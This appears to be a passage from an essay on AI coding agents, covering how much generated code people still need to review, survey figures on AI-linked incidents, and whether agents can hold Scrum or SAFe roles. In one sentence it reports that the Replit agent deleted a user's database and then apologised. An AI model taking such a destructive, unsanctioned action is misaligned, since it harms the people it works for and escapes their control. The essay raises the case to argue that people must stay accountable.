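In July 2026, Willison reported in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Code team uses an agent through Slack that now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. The team builds the agent and knows the code it works on, so few other teams should expect the same. The 65% is also a share of merged work, so it excludes work the agent started and the team discarded. HULA's merge rate at Atlassian was far higher than its overall success rate for the same reason.

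### Does anyone still need to read the code?

In June 2026, Osmani argued that agents have moved the hard part of engineering from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. He already considered it unrealistic for a person to read every line. He wrote that people should decide whether a change is worth making and look closely wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. By September, in *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) had dropped his earlier advice to review all generated code, but he insisted that every change needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it. Osmani works on Claude Code at Anthropic and acknowledges that he isn't neutral.

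"I don't read code anymore," writes Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*. He thinks that most other developers should stop too, except on critical systems where a failure could cost lives. His process works like this:

1. Bronsdon defines the task and its constraints.
2. An agent writes the change, inspects it and runs the automatic checks, and goes back to fix whatever fails.
3. Agents based on a different family of models review the change.
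4. A "team lead" model verifies their findings, reruns the checks on the final version and decides whether it is ready to merge.
5. Bronsdon questions the team lead about exceptions and makes the decisions that need human judgment.

A company that sells memory for AI agents sponsors Bronsdon's newsletter, and he has consulted for one of the model services he uses.

Neither Osmani nor Bronsdon wants a person to read everything, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. They differ mainly over who decides that a change needs no human attention. Osmani also has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk, but he spends a few minutes on the ones they rate as safe and decides himself whether to merge them. In Bronsdon's process a model makes that decision, and he sees what it escalates to him. If all the models misread something in the same way, as in the three-week example, none of them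 flags the problem to him.

There is good evidence that people can't keep reading at the old rate. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, the amount of code in each change that a person submitted rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer by 51%. Together that is roughly

2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

times as much code per developer, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling. Houck also found in earlier research that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on reviews, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

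It's much less clear whether developers can safely stop reading the code. Osmani cites data from the analytics company Faros AI showing that, as teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% and incidents per pull request more than tripled. These teams also produced more and larger changes, so the data can't show how many of the incidents a reviewer would have prevented.

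A survey on debugging from July and August 2026, which the press reported in October, looks even more alarming. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, as InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, gives the main figures from 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies:

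- 81% had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.
- 79% said that they release software no faster than before AI.
- Their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week on debugging and 9.8 on producing code.
- 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it.

The company that commissioned the survey profits if managers worry about debugging, and the answers are managers' estimates rather than measurements. The first figure depends heavily on the size of the companies. If one change in 600 causes an incident, a company that releases 1,000 changes in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI-written changes fail often, and it has no figure for incidents caused by human-written code over the same months. All the respondents make critical software on complex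 codebases, which overlaps with Bronsdon's exception, so his advice for less critical code remains untested.

The 35% is the most useful number here, although it is also a guess. It suggests that many companies have stopped reading some of their code closely without deciding to. Bronsdon at least put other checks in place first.

Code review isn't a reliable safeguard either. According to Osmani, Anthropic estimated that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Osmani points out that careful people had already missed most of these bugs.

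None of these figures compares similar changes that people did and didn't read, so the dispute can't be settled with them. A team can still reason about its own case. Osmani names two costs that matter: checking work that nobody read, and undoing a failure that the checks missed. If reading a change takes r hours, finds a fault that everything else missed with probability q, and such a fault costs L hours to put right, then reading pays off when

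qL > r.

Suppose that reading a change takes half an hour and finds such a fault in one change out of 50. Each fault found then takes 25 hours of reading, which is worthwhile if the average fault would waste more time than that. A misplaced button on the renewal page would waste far less, but wrong fines for thousands of borrowers could easily waste more. Some losses, such as people's trust in the library, can't be measured in hours.

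The formula covers only defects, but people also review code for other reasons. Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments in 2013 and found that only 14% were about defects, as Osmani recounts. The rest served to teach, share context or suggest a better approach. Allspaw (2026) argues in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* that an experienced engineer's confusion about a change is itself a finding, because it means that the code is too complex or its purpose unclear. A model can process the same code without difficulty and leave the problem unreported. The argument is strong as long as people have to maintain the code and weaker if agents do all the maintenance, though someone may still need to understand the code when the agents fail to fix it.

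Greiler writes in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that much of the first review now takes place between one developer and an agent, so colleagues learn nothing from it. A team that reads less code needs another way to share the knowledge its members would gain from reviews. Laycock (2026) suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that teams may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems all along.

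In *The end of manual code review?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the head of JetBrains, which sells programming tools, expects manual code review to last two more years. The users in the Berlin survey would probably accept part of that forecast. They are evenly split on whether a person or an agent should look for gaps and risks, but only 6% would leave the final decision to ship mainly to an agent, as Bronsdon does.

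### Can an agent hold a Scrum or SAFe role?

Project managers have long used a chart called RACI to list who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. Ververs and colleagues apply it to the four early adopters. An agent can be responsible for a few tasks but is never accountable for the result. Developers can consult the agent about unfamiliar code, and they have to inform it of whatever matters for the job.

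Scrum defines its roles as accountabilities, so by this reasoning an agent can do a role's work but cannot hold the role. The Scrum Guide, the official description of Scrum, allows a Product Owner to delegate work but leaves the Product Owner accountable for it. An agent can draft the renewal story and its acceptance criteria, but if borrowers are fined because the criteria were wrong, the library still needs to know who accepted those criteria.

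However good an agent is, accountability stays with people, because the agent has no job or reputation to lose. Osmani's reason is that "you cannot page a model at 3am", which is wrong if taken literally, since a model is easier to reach at that hour than any engineer. The Replit agent apologised at length for deleting Lemkin's database, but it lost nothing by doing so. An accountable person has a reason to be careful beforehand and the authority to put things right afterwards. Better models only reduce how much that person has to check.

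Each role therefore splits along a different line:

| Role | Work an agent can do | What remains with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Product Owner | Draft stories, find duplicates, propose an order | Decide what is worth building and accept the result |
| Developer | Write, test and review code | Answer for the quality of what the team releases |
| Scrum Master | Track delays and prepare meetings | Settle conflicts and persuade managers to remove obstacles |
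| Release Train Engineer | Compare the teams' plans and list dependencies | Get teams to agree when their priorities clash |
| System Architect | Suggest designs and list their drawbacks | Choose a direction that several teams will have to live with |

In SAFe, a lot of the remaining work happens between teams. An agent may be the first to detect that the renewal page has to wait for the catalogue service. If the catalogue team has promised its next sprint to someone else, a better list of dependencies won't free any time. People with authority over both teams have to decide which promise to break.

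Scrum's events may change more than its accountabilities. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* describes agents that work a "night shift" while people review and make decisions during the day, a pattern it describes as very different from the usual sequence of Scrum events. A team that gets finished code every morning may not want to wait two weeks for a sprint review. The team would need the librarians' opinion more often, but the librarians have other work to do. McKinsey sells advice on such reorganisations, and its own results are mixed. Ververs and colleagues report that a quarter of organisations at least doubled their productivity, while 30% became less productive.

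It can also become unclear who is accountable when everyone on a team has agents. Suppose the Product Owner's agent writes "three weeks", the developer's agent counts them from the wrong date, and a reviewer's agent approves the code. All three people can truthfully say they delegated the work, and none of them made the decision that went wrong. Jira lists the developer who started the session as the author of the pull request, but that person may never have seen the discussion behind the acceptance criteria. It helps to agree beforehand on one person for each decision, such as the Product Owner for the meaning of "three weeks" and a named developer for the release.

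That person also needs enough time to do it properly. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a developer who works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and releases about 40 pull requests a day. If Chen spent an eight-hour day only reviewing them, each would get 12 minutes. Chen relies instead on detailed plans written in advance and an automatic check he built for the code, which may be reasonable for someone with no colleagues and no old system to protect. An employee with the same load and less control over the plan is in a worse position. One of the Berlin respondents wrote that reviewing an agent's work soon becomes so dull that "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". Signing identifies someone to blame, but it makes the release safer only if that person has enough time to review the work and the authority to reject it.
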